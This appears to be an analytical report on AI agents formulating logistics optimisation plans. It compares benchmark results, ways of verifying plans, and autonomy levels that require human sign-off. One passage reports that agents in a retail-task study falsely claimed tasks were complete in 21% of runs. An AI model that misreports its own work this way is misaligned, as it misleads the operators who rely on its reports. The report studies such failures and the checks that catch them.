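OR-License, the October benchmark on which agents used solvers less often than experts did, has 31 tasks from paid projects worth $3.68 million in total. About 14 of the tasks concern logistics, including distribution networks, stock levels, warehouse picking and grocery delivery. Eight of these involve moving bicycles between the stations of a bike-sharing scheme, so an agent that does this well gets credit for it several times.

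In the grocery task, the agent dispatches vans in 18 batches over three days, and it must have delivered everything by the end of each day. It sees only the orders that customers have confirmed so far, and it can't undo a batch.

The brief leaves out some of the rules on purpose, and the agent can ask a simulated client about them. Experts wrote a catalogue of facts for each task. A language model picks the facts that answer a question, an ordinary program checks that the client may reveal them, and a language model puts them into words. Wang and colleagues tested this client on 204 questions, five times each, and it answered 192 of them correctly every time, so its mistakes probably explain few of the agents' failures. It also answers at once and accepts up to 200 questions, which most real clients would not do.

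The benchmark's main score combines feasibility and quality:

```
quality = expert's cost / agent's cost
score   = share of feasible plans × average quality of the feasible plans
```

For profits, the quality ratio is inverted. The experts' plans, which the clients had accepted, score 1 by definition. An infeasible plan scores 0, and if a task has several test cases, one infeasible case makes the whole delivery infeasible. An agent that delivers feasible plans for eight of ten tasks, on average 2% better than the experts' plans, scores 0.8 × 1.02 = 0.816.

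Each of the 11 models attempted every task five times in Claude Code. Three of them also ran in Codex. The table shows seven of the 11.

| Model | Feasible plans | Quality of feasible plans | Score | Score in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 88.39% | 97.92% | 86.55% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.52% | 100.59% | 85.02% | 93.59% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.58% | 100.43% | 82.94% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.42% | 100.03% | 77.44% | |
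| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.68% | 99.44% | 69.28% | 78.27% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 62.58% | 101.01% | 63.21% | 34.42% |
| Hy3 | 45.16% | 96.92% | 43.77% | |

When the agents delivered a feasible plan, it was about as good as the experts'. Even for Hy3, which failed more often than it succeeded, feasible plans averaged within about 3% of the experts'. Grok 4.6 scored 13.45 points below the experts, and infeasible plans accounted for 11.61 of those points (86%). The quality figures may slightly overstate how well the weaker models plan, because each model's average covers only the tasks where it produced a feasible plan, and those may be the easier ones.

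A run cost $4.26 on average with GPT-5.6 Sol and $14.86 with Grok 4.6, while the original projects took about two experts an average of 4.7 months. The comparison is unfair to the experts, who presumably spent much of that time gathering information that the simulated client could give an agent in seconds.

### What a different harness changes

GPT-5.6 Sol's feasibility rose from 84.52% in Claude Code to 92.90% in Codex, the highest score. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained nine points from the same change, but GLM-5.3-Flash lost 29 points. Grok 4.6 didn't run in Codex, so its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in the main comparison is weak evidence that it is the better model. A company should test the combination of model and harness that it plans to use.

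A harness designed for such work can also help. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VERAS*, added task-specific checks and a separate agent that examines each plan. In October they reported that their harness passed 46 ORAgentBench tasks (42.99%), compared with 38 for Codex using the same language model.

Results vary between runs even when the harness is fixed. The spread that Wang and colleagues give for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex appears to be the standard deviation between full runs of the benchmark. If so, at least one of the five runs produced a feasible plan for all 31 tasks, and the worst failed on five or six. A single run could therefore have given a feasibility rate anywhere from about 81% to 100%.

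### Where paid projects went wrong

Wang and colleagues also had experts identify the errors in the agents' runs. Programming and delivery mistakes were the largest group for only two of the 11 models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Hy3, and made up about a third of the errors for each. For Claude Opus 5, 42.7% of the errors concerned fixed constraints, such as a capacity limit. For Grok 4.6, 69.0% concerned either the objective or the treatment of uncertainty. About a quarter of the errors by Hy4 preview and GLM-5.3-Flash were in carrying the state of a system forward, such as using today's closing stock as tomorrow's opening stock. One run can contain several errors, so these figures don't show the share of failures that each kind caused.

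Many such errors begin with a business rule that the agent misunderstood. The client could explain the rules, but the agents asked between 86.7% and 98.3% of their questions, depending on the model, before writing any code for the solver.

Later questions were often useful. Among early questions, between 10.6% and 37.0% led to the confirmed solution of a specific problem. For Hy4 preview, the figure was about 71% for questions it asked when it had a complete plan that hadn't yet passed its own checks. This comparison is limited because there were few late questions, and early ones are often just requests for a rule, which have less chance to solve anything. Still, a strange result is a good reason to go back to the client. If the solver leaves a van empty all day, the planner may know that the van is in the workshop or that the agent has misread its capacity.

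The agents were also inconsistent in following up problems. Wang and colleagues looked for cases where an agent formed a testable explanation, ran an experiment, interpreted the result and changed something because of it. Grok 4.6 completed all four steps for 45% of the problems worth investigating, and Muse Spark 1.3 for 24%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the second-best score in the main comparison, but it formed no testable explanation in 41% of cases.

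*From Questions to Decisions* (November 2026) includes 43 optimisation tasks in which people know facts that change the best plan but aren't in the records, such as an unwritten rule or something true only that day. In the hard tasks, which include shared-ride routing and crew scheduling, missing one of these facts often makes the plan infeasible.

### Building and revising from company files

*OR-Space* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) isolated the difficulty of working from files by spreading each of the 100 IndustryOR problems over a folder with a business document and data tables. In one set of tasks, the agent builds a formulation from scratch. In a second, it revises a formulation after the business rules change, with access to the old program, and in a third it answers questions about the results. An answer to a building or revising task counts as correct if the solver returns "optimal"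 with an objective value within 1% of the reference, without any check of the plan itself.

Of the 20 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at both building (72%) and revising (81%). DeepSeek V4 Pro built 67% correctly. With 100 tasks, the standard error of a 72% score is about 4.5 points, so Gemini's lead in building could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 built 59% and revised 79% correctly.

To find out how much the files mattered, Zhou and colleagues gave six models the same material as one long prompt. Average scores rose by 8.2 points for building and 12.2 for revising. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score stayed at 72% for building but rose from 81% to 94% for revising. A company's data is usually spread over far more files than these folders contain, so single-prompt benchmarks probably overstate how well an agent would do with that data.

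Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to build a correct optimisation model 28 times. In 11 cases it connected data to the wrong quantity, in eight it invented a constraint, and in only six did it make a mathematical modelling mistake. In a task about pilot training, the correct answer was 125 trained pilots, but Gemini maximised the number of combat jets instead, and the solver returned "optimal" with a value of 25.

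Starting from an old program helped most of the stronger models but hurt some of the others. Gemini 3 Flash got 68% of problems right when building a program but only 45% when revising one, because it often copied parts of the old code that no longer applied. Models that revised well did not always explain well. Gemini 2.5 Pro revised 69% of the problems correctly but scored only 32 out of 100 for its explanations, so it could give a planner a good plan with an unreliable account of why the plan is good.

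GPT-5-mini's building score was 58% with Gurobi but 8% with COPT, even though the scripts were supposed to work with any solver and the harness attached the solver afterwards. A drop this large may be due more to a fault in the set-up than to the model, which is a reason for caution about the benchmark itself.

### Why the scores differ so much

| | OR-Space (May) | ORAgentBench (June) | OR-License (October) |
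|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 to build, 100 to revise, 100 to explain | 107 | 31 |
| Origin | IndustryOR problems spread over files | Papers, earlier benchmarks, operations, public data | Paid projects |
| Client | None | None | Simulated |
| Time | 2 minutes to run the script | 45 minutes for the agent, 5 for the final run | Up to 12 hours, and 1 hour per solver call |
| Success | Objective value within 1% of the reference | Feasible and near the reference or better | Feasible, with credit in proportion to quality |
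| Best result | 72% building, 81% revising | 35.51% in the original tests | 86.55% in Claude Code, 93.59% in Codex |

A plan's score depends heavily on how the benchmark defines success. In the two-depot case, the agent swapped the depots' capacities and produced a feasible plan that cost 280 instead of 260. The plan would fail in OR-Space because it costs 7.7% too much, and in ORAgentBench because the reference is a proven optimum and the tolerance is small. In OR-License it would earn 260 / 280, or 93% of full credit.

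Four models were tested on both OR-Space and ORAgentBench, so differences between models don't explain the gap in scores between the two benchmarks. GPT-5.4 built 59% of the formulations in OR-Space and passed 35.51% of ORAgentBench, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 67% and 27%. The order of the two models also changed, so rankings on small, well-defined problems are a poor guide to rankings on larger ones.

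OR-License is harder to compare because none of its models took the other two tests. Its scores are higher partly because it gives partial credit. GPT-5.4's plans in ORAgentBench were feasible in 57% of tasks, and OR-License would have given partial credit for many of the 23 that missed the quality threshold. Even so, GPT-5.4 would have scored far below the 88.39% that Grok 4.6 reached. Newer models, more time and a client who can explain unclear rules probably all contributed to the difference, but nobody has varied these one at a time. Problem size doesn't seem to be the reason, since Wang and colleagues estimate that their tasks range from about 40 variables to more than 11 million.

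For a dispatcher who can accept a plan that is 3% too expensive, the feasibility figures are more relevant than ORAgentBench's pass rate. OR-License gives agents 12 hours and a simulated client to answer their questions, so its scores are too optimistic for her if she needs a plan sooner and nobody is available to answer questions.

### Later models

All these scores belong to models that have successors. ORAgentBench tested models from the first half of 2026, and Wang and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. The nearest evidence on those two comes from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks in many industries. Snorkel AI lists pass rates of 38.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 34.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 32.2% for Claude Opus 5, which scored 77.44% in OR-License. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with 45.9% on a revised version with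 122 public tasks. Newer models seem to be better at long tasks in general, but these figures don't show how many more feasible delivery plans they would produce.

Agents are also attempting harder optimisation problems. *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026) describes November tests in which coding agents wrote their own solvers for scheduling problems that were still unsolved. The agents had no commercial solver, and they changed the standard formulation when it gave poor results. Job-shop problems have clear rules, however, so such tests are unlikely to reveal the misunderstandings that spoiled many plans in ORAgentBench and OR-License.

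### Success once and success every time

A distributor that plans its deliveries every morning needs a feasible plan every morning, and an average success rate can make that look more likely than it is. Suppose an agent works out each day's plan from scratch and has an 88.39% chance of a feasible plan, the same as Grok 4.6's average. Assume also that the chance is the same every day and that a failure on one day makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely. Then the chance of having no infeasible plan is

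```
five working days:     0.8839^5  = 0.54
twenty working days:   0.8839^20 = 0.08
```

With the 92.90% that GPT-5.6 Sol reached in Codex, the chance for twenty days is still only 23%.

Runs rarely succeed or fail independently, so an estimate that assumes they do can be too high or too low. If the agent writes one program and the company reuses it, a correct program may work for months, while one that lacks a constraint can fail every time that constraint matters. Success also depends heavily on the task, so an agent that averages 88% may deliver a feasible plan nearly every time for one company and hardly ever for another.

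Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro three times on all 107 tasks, and it passed an average of 29 per run. It passed 14 tasks in all three runs and 47 at least once. Only one of those 14 was among the 34 hard tasks. If every task had offered the same independent 27% chance of success, the model would have passed about two tasks in all three runs and about 66 at least once, so its successes were concentrated on certain tasks. Still, about half of the passes in a typical run were on tasks that it failed in at least one other run.

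The OR-License results allow a similar calculation. Over five runs, the standard deviation for a task is 0.447 if the agent succeeds once or four times, 0.548 if it succeeds two or three times, and zero if all five results are the same. Wang and colleagues publish the average of these deviations over the 31 tasks. For each of the three models below, only one way of dividing the tasks among these three values matches the published average. The results are for Claude Code and cover only feasibility.

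| Model | Average feasibility | Feasible in all five runs | Feasible in some runs | Never feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 88.39% | 24 or 25 tasks | 6 tasks | 0 or 1 task |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.52% | 20 or 21 tasks | 10 tasks | 0 or 1 task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.42% | 22 or 23 tasks | 3 tasks | 5 or 6 tasks |

Claude Opus 5 has a lower average than GPT-5.6 Sol but delivered a feasible plan every time on more tasks. It usually succeeded on every run of a task or on none, so a company that ran it five times on its own planning problem would probably learn whether it could do the job. GPT-5.6 Sol had mixed results on nearly a third of the tasks, so one good plan in a demonstration would be weaker evidence that it could do the job reliably.

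Mixed results also mean that a second attempt often succeeds where the first failed. At $4.26 a run, five attempts with GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $21. In the tests, five attempts produced at least one feasible plan for at least 30 of the 31 tasks. But the tests relied on a hidden verifier to identify the feasible plans, and a company without its own verifier would have no reliable way to tell which of the five plans its drivers could follow.

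## What checks catch and when a person should approve

A company that has five plans and no verifier can first check what the solver reported for each one and rule out any whose run crashed or came back "infeasible". This check would miss all three errors worked through in the two-depot case (swapped stocks, orders written as maximums and a missing store), because the solver reported "optimal" each time.

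The optimality gap shows when a search stopped too early, but it does not test the formulation, and it is zero for all three errors. A separately calculated minimum cost is more useful. Sending every pallet from the cheaper depot costs 260, so no real plan can cost less, and one line of code would reject the plans costing 0 and 155. The plan costing 280 passes this test, because a real shortage at depot B could have the same effect.

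Diagnosis of conflicting constraints starts only after the solver returns "infeasible". It helps when figures contradict each other, for example if the agent enters B's stock as 4 instead of 40. A formulation that lacks a constraint permits more plans than it should, which makes a conflict less likely. None of the three errors triggers a diagnosis.

### Provoking a failure

A harness can also test a formulation by making the problem infeasible on purpose. If it changes store 3's order to 1,000 pallets, a correct formulation becomes infeasible, since the depots hold only 70 in total. The formulation without store 3 still returns 155, and the one that treats orders as maximums still returns 0, so the test catches both errors. The formulation with swapped stocks also becomes infeasible, so the test misses that error.

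*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* derives a set of such tests from optimisation theory. For example, the cost of the best plan can't rise when more stock is available or fall when a freight rate increases. In an evaluation from July, the tests flagged none of 326 correct formulations and took about 0.014 seconds for each. The table shows how many deliberately introduced mistakes they caught.

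| Mistake | With a trusted description of the constraints | With only the agent's own formulation |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising instead of maximising, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
| Reversed constraint | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Two limits swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| Missing constraint | 42.9% | 0% |
| One figure ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% |

Without a trusted description, the tests can't detect a missing constraint because nothing in the formulation refers to it. Swapped limits are especially hard to detect when they are the stock figures of two depots, because both figures play the same role and extra stock at either depot still lowers the cost or leaves it unchanged.

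Avoiding false alarms also depends on knowing what each number means. When Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, inferred these meanings from the request, the tests flagged 155 of 562 formulations that had the right optimal value. About three-quarters of these flags came from numbers the model had mislabelled. Skipping a test when the label disagreed with the formulation cut the flags from 155 to 13, but it also cut the share of wrong formulations caught from 27.6% to 15.9%.

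### Programs that check the plan

A verifier ignores the formulation and tests the finished plan against the original data. Programmers usually test code by comparing its output with a known right answer, but *VeriSimpl* (2026) points out that producing reliable test cases for an optimisation program is itself a hard optimisation problem. Checking whether a plan obeys the rules is much easier. For the two depots, a verifier could look like this:

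```python
problems = []
for depot in stock:
    if sum(plan[depot].values()) > stock[depot]:
        problems.append(f"{depot} ships more than it holds")
for store in orders:
    if sum(plan[d].get(store, 0) for d in stock) != orders[store]:
        problems.append(f"store {store} does not get its order")
cost = sum(rates[d][s] * n for d in plan for s, n in plan[d].items())
if abs(cost - reported_cost) > 0.01:
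    problems.append("the reported cost is wrong")
```

A verifier checks only the rules its author thought of. This program has no rule against negative shipments, so it would accept a plan that sends 30 pallets from A to store 1 and minus 10 from B, at a total cost of 250.

An agent that misreads the problem may repeat the mistake when it writes the verifier, as happened with the hospital's double-booked robotic scope. Ma and colleagues call this a correlated specification error.

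The VERAS harness separates checking from planning. It first looks for missing or malformed output. Fixed programs then test the plan against the constraints they cover and record the ones they don't. If there are any uncovered constraints, a second agent, which cannot change anything, reads the task and the plan in a fresh conversation and searches for violations. The harness rejects a revision that makes the known violations worse.

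With GPT-5.4, VERAS passed five more hard and three more easy ORAgentBench tasks than Codex, but no more medium ones. In the recorded repairs, VERAS fixed missing or malformed output 15 times but reduced a detected constraint violation only three times.

Ma and colleagues also removed the second agent and reran six hard tasks, and the number of passes fell from five to zero. This drop is weaker evidence for an independent reviewer than it appears, because the full system had done unusually well on these six tasks. It had passed only 12 of all 34 hard tasks, so a rerun of the six would probably have produced fewer passes even with the second agent. Ma and colleagues didn't rerun the full system for comparison. They also used failures on the benchmark to improve the harness, so its gains on new tasks may be smaller.

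### A second formulation

The company can catch the swapped stocks by having a second agent formulate the problem from the original request. If the second agent gets the stocks right, its best plan costs 260 instead of 280, and the difference shows that one of the two formulations is wrong. This check requires another run, and somebody still has to find out which formulation to trust.

Comparing only the costs can miss a difference between two formulations that doesn't change the cost that day. In ORSMT, Zhang and colleagues compare the rules themselves. A logic solver searches for a plan that one formulation allows and the other forbids. For the swapped stocks, it could return a plan that ships 35 pallets from A, which the correct formulation forbids, and an analyst can see at once which line to check. If the logic solver proves that no such plan exists in either direction, the two formulations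 allow exactly the same plans.

The method takes a median of 0.65 seconds on small problems, but within ten seconds it decided only four of the 14 problems with at least 1,000 constraints. It also requires the corresponding variables to be identified. *SOVER* (2026), a similar system, uses a language model to match them and acknowledges that this step is hard to audit.

Even a proof that two formulations agree doesn't show that either is right. Zhang and colleagues used ORSMT to repair outputs from six Qwen2.5 models, often by rebuilding the code from the mathematics or the mathematics from the code. Afterwards the two matched in 88.2% of cases, but they both matched and gave the right answer in only 40.2%. Rebuilding one from the other also copies any misreading. For a useful comparison, the second agent should see only the request and the data, and preferably run on a different model.

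*TriVAL* (2026) checks each step, from request to mathematics to code, before the next begins, to stop misreadings earlier. That limits how far a mistake spreads, but the first check still depends on reading the request correctly.

### Simulating the plan

Simulation shows how a plan would work with queues, delays and breakdowns, which the other checks usually leave out. In the two-depot case, a simulator given the real orders would show stores going without pallets under the second and third errors. The 280 plan would still run smoothly, because it is feasible. Simulation also can't expose a mistake that the simulator itself contains, as happened with the crane in the wind-turbine workshop.

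Testing several programs together can expose faults that checks on each program miss. *OptiLoop* (2026) tests programs written by a language model. Each program optimises its own part of a problem and responds to signals from a coordinator. A logistics company could have one such program per depot. Over 40 test scenarios, 45% of the results matched the reference objective without checks, and 66% matched after separate checks on each program. Checking and repairing the programs' behaviour under coordination raised this to 80%, and the full system reached 93%.

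The table applies each check to the three errors.

| Check | Stocks swapped (280) | Orders as maximums (0) | Store 3 missing (155) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver status | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Optimality gap | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Minimum cost calculated separately | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Conflict diagnosis | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Impossible order for store 3 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
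| Independent verifier | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Second formulation, if it avoids the mistake | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Simulation with the real orders | Missed | Caught | Caught |

### Language models as reviewers

A company could use another language model to check whether a formulation is right. In *Opt-Verifier*, one model translates the finished formulation back into plain words, and a second compares the result with the request. Another pair of models does the same with the solution, looking for absurdities such as more water leaving a reservoir than enters it. With GPT-4o-mini, the system solved 45% of the problems in the IndustryOR benchmark, compared with 29% without the formulation check and 41% without the solution check.

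Its reviewers seem less reliable than the paper suggests. On 30 correct formulations and 270 altered ones, between 83% and 93% of their rejections were right, depending on the difficulty and the type of check. But with that mix, 90% of rejections would have been right for a reviewer that rejected everything.

Zhang and colleagues found that Opt-Verifier's formulation check flagged 86.9% of proven mismatches between mathematics and code, but also 58.2% of proven matches. They count the flagged matches as false alarms, which is a little harsh, because mathematics and code can match each other and still misrepresent the request. Even if every flag on a matching pair with a wrong answer was justified, the check still flagged at least 28% of matching pairs with a right answer. When Opt-Verifier also made repairs, the number of right answers rose from 4,931 to 7,070, but it made 511 right answers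 wrong.

*Falsification-Based Verification* compared several reviewers on 132 altered formulations and 60 correct ones.

| Reviewer | Altered formulations approved | Correct formulations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.9% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, one answer | 8.3% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, vote of five answers | 6.8% | 11.7% |
| Solver-based tests | 52.3% | 0% |

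The count of false approvals overstates the problem because 24 of the alterations, such as doubling every cost, did no harm. Without those, DeepSeek-V4-flash approved only 2.8% of the altered formulations with a single answer. Most of the formulations it wrongly rejected allowed fractions, although the benchmark's own formulations allowed them too. The two methods work well together because a failed solver test comes with a proof, while the language model catches more errors but sometimes rejects a correct formulation.

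Splitting a review among specialists can also reduce false alarms. In Li and colleagues' OptArgus experiments, which used DeepSeek-V3.2, a single reviewer judged only 48.3% of 484 correct formulations and programs to be error-free. A group of reviewers for objectives, variables, constraints and code raised that to 85.3%. The group was also better at detecting mistakes that language models had made by themselves, though it still missed many.

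Outside optimisation, *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) tested a final reviewer on 229 runs of retail tasks. The reviewer rejected 61% of the invalid runs and 17% of the correct ones. Agents wrongly reported a task as complete in 21% of runs, compared with 58% in a minimal set-up. But 54 of the 130 runs the reviewer let through were invalid, because so many of the original runs were invalid.

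Suppose 12 of an agent's 100 plans are infeasible, roughly the rate for Grok 4.6 in OR-License. A reviewer with DeepSeek-V4-flash's five-vote error rates would approve about one of the 12 and reject about ten of the 88 good plans. A reviewer with the retail reviewer's error rates would approve about five bad plans and reject 15 good ones. How strict a reviewer should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) argues that a reviewer of scientific solutions should hardly ever reject a valid one, because valid solutions are rare. A distributor can usually reuse yesterday's routes, so it can accept more false rejections to avoid sending out a bad plan.

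### Four levels of autonomy

How much checking a company needs depends on what the agent may do with its answer.

| Level | What the agent may do | Suitable controls |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a plan | Read the current plan and its data | Read-only access, figures copied directly from the solver, logs |
| Run a scenario | Change inputs in a copy and solve it | Approved tools, a time budget, a clear label that the live plan is unchanged |
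| Recommend | Propose a plan for use | A verifier, a comparison with the current plan, human sign-off |
| Execute within limits | Release a plan that meets fixed conditions | Limits on cost and change, a fallback plan, human sign-off for exceptions |

The earlier controls still apply at the higher levels. Even the first level needs a log, because an explanation can mislead a planner without any goods being moved. The harness should write the log instead of the agent. A useful log contains the request, the inputs, the formulation, the solver's version and status, the result of each check and the name of whoever approved the plan.

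For the fourth level, the company has to state its limits precisely enough for a program to enforce them. A distributor whose vans leave at six might use a rule like this:

```
release the plan without asking if
    the verifier finds no violation
    and the cost per ordered pallet is 90% to 110% of the usual figure
    and at most 10% of the stops move to another van
    and the solver finished before 05:00
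otherwise ask the planner
if she has not answered by 05:30, use the fallback plan
```

The lower limit on cost is easy to forget because a low cost seems good. It would stop the plans costing 0 and 155 even if the verifier failed. The plan costing 280, which is 7.7% more than it should cost, would be released. A tighter upper limit would stop it, but would also send the planner many correct plans on days with unusual orders.

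The harness should measure changes against the last plan that a person approved. If it compares each plan only with the previous day's, a 10% limit lets the agent move up to half of the stops in five days without a person's approval. The verifier should also check the fallback plan, because yesterday's routes leave out any customer who ordered for the first time today.

Before letting the agent release any plans automatically, a company can have it plan alongside its planners and compare the results. The trial needs to be long, because an agent that fails on 14% of days still has about a 5% chance of getting through 20 days without a failure, assuming that each day is independent. By the same calculation, a failure rate of about 3% is still plausible after 100 days without a failure. The company should restart the trial when it changes the language model, because a new model may make different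 mistakes.

### What a planner's approval adds

A planner knows things that no verifier includes, such as which customer refuses deliveries before nine. Ghiani, Solazzo and Elia (2024), in *Integrating Large Language Models and Optimization in Semi-Structured Decision Making*, argue that people often discover their own preferences only when they see a plan. In their design, which they illustrate with a last-mile delivery system, the language model describes the plan in terms of customers, orders and vehicles, and the planner comments on it. The model turns her comments into new constraints or different weights in the objective, and the cycle repeats until she is satisfied. Review then improves the formulation as well as catching mistakes, and a company loses that improvement if its planners see only the exceptions.

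Planners can also approve bad plans, especially ones that look profitable, like GPT-5.4's invalid 3D-printing plan. Most dispatchers can't read a formulation, and those who can may not have time at five in the morning. Experts make mistakes too. *Falsification-Based Verification* found that the official formulations of a widely used benchmark did not match its published answers on 18 of 207 problems.

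False alarms make this worse. If three in four warnings are groundless, as with the mislabelled numbers, a busy planner will probably start dismissing them unread. Warnings are still worth having when a bad plan is expensive. With the solver-based tests in the same study, reviewing the flagged formulations was worthwhile once a missed mistake cost more than 1.41 times as much as a review, and a truckload sent to the wrong city costs far more than that.

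Whether the planner catches an error therefore depends a good deal on what the harness shows her. If it shows only the 280 plan, she sees every store supplied and has no reason to object. If it also shows "Depot A holds 40 pallets, depot B holds 30", she may notice the swap that most of the automated checks missed. A list of stops that have moved since yesterday is also easier to judge than 200 complete routes.

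*Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) describes a procedure for reviewing benchmark problems. One expert at first sees only the problem statement, while another sees the reference formulations and the test results. They submit their judgements separately before comparing them. Companies could adapt this procedure for expensive decisions. For a new depot, the operations manager could list the requirements any acceptable plan must meet before she sees the agent's proposal, while an analyst examines the formulation. She is then less likely to accept a plan just because it looks reasonable.

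Published accounts of planners using such systems contain little evidence of how well the planners review answers. Microsoft and Huawei reported time savings and accuracy or planners' opinions, but not how often planners approved a wrong answer.

### What companies let agents do

JD.com, a Chinese online retailer with more than ten million products, uses an agent to help plan sales, purchasing and stock. *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes this Supply Chain Planning Agent. When a planner asks for the computer department's November sales plan, the agent retrieves the department's standard procedure and divides the work into tasks. It writes database queries, then analyses the results with Python code built from four simple operations (filtering, transforming, grouping and sorting). It can also call forecasting functions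 that the company already trusts. After each task, it revises the list of remaining tasks. Another agent compares actual sales with the plan and recommends corrections.

The resulting plan sets a sales target of 120 million yuan, 15% above the previous period, and proposes raising the holiday promotion budget by 150%. The printed example contains no calculation of whether the extra sales would pay for the promotion, and a manager should ask for one before approving the plan.

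Qi and colleagues report that, in real replenishment work at JD.com, the weekly time spent processing and analysing data fell by about 40%, the share of plans within 5% of the actual figures rose by 22%, and stock availability rose by 2–3%. Few agents have results from actual operations. But the researchers describe no comparison group, so better forecasts or a calmer season could explain part of the improvement. They also don't report how much stock JD.com held, and a retailer can improve availability by buying more.

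Qi and colleagues say the system can support automated replenishment decisions, but they don't explain which decisions need approval. It recommends corrections to staff, which suggests the third level. Microsoft's agent works at the first two levels. It answers planners' what-if questions, while a conventional optimiser makes the hourly decisions. Huawei's agent also explains plans and runs scenarios. Gurobi's Modeler can write and test a formulation by itself, but Gurobi leaves the final verification to its customers.

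Companies seem to be adopting these tools quickly. Gurobi (2026) reported from its October survey that generative AI use is growing as companies build optimisation into their daily work. A year earlier, Gurobi (2025) had found that only 6% of the commercial users it surveyed combined generative AI with optimisation, while 24% were experimenting and 30% were interested but hadn't started. Gurobi sells solvers and now agents, so it has an interest in showing growing demand. The 2025 respondents also already used optimisation, so the figures don't show how many companies without analysts are letting an agent plan their deliveries.
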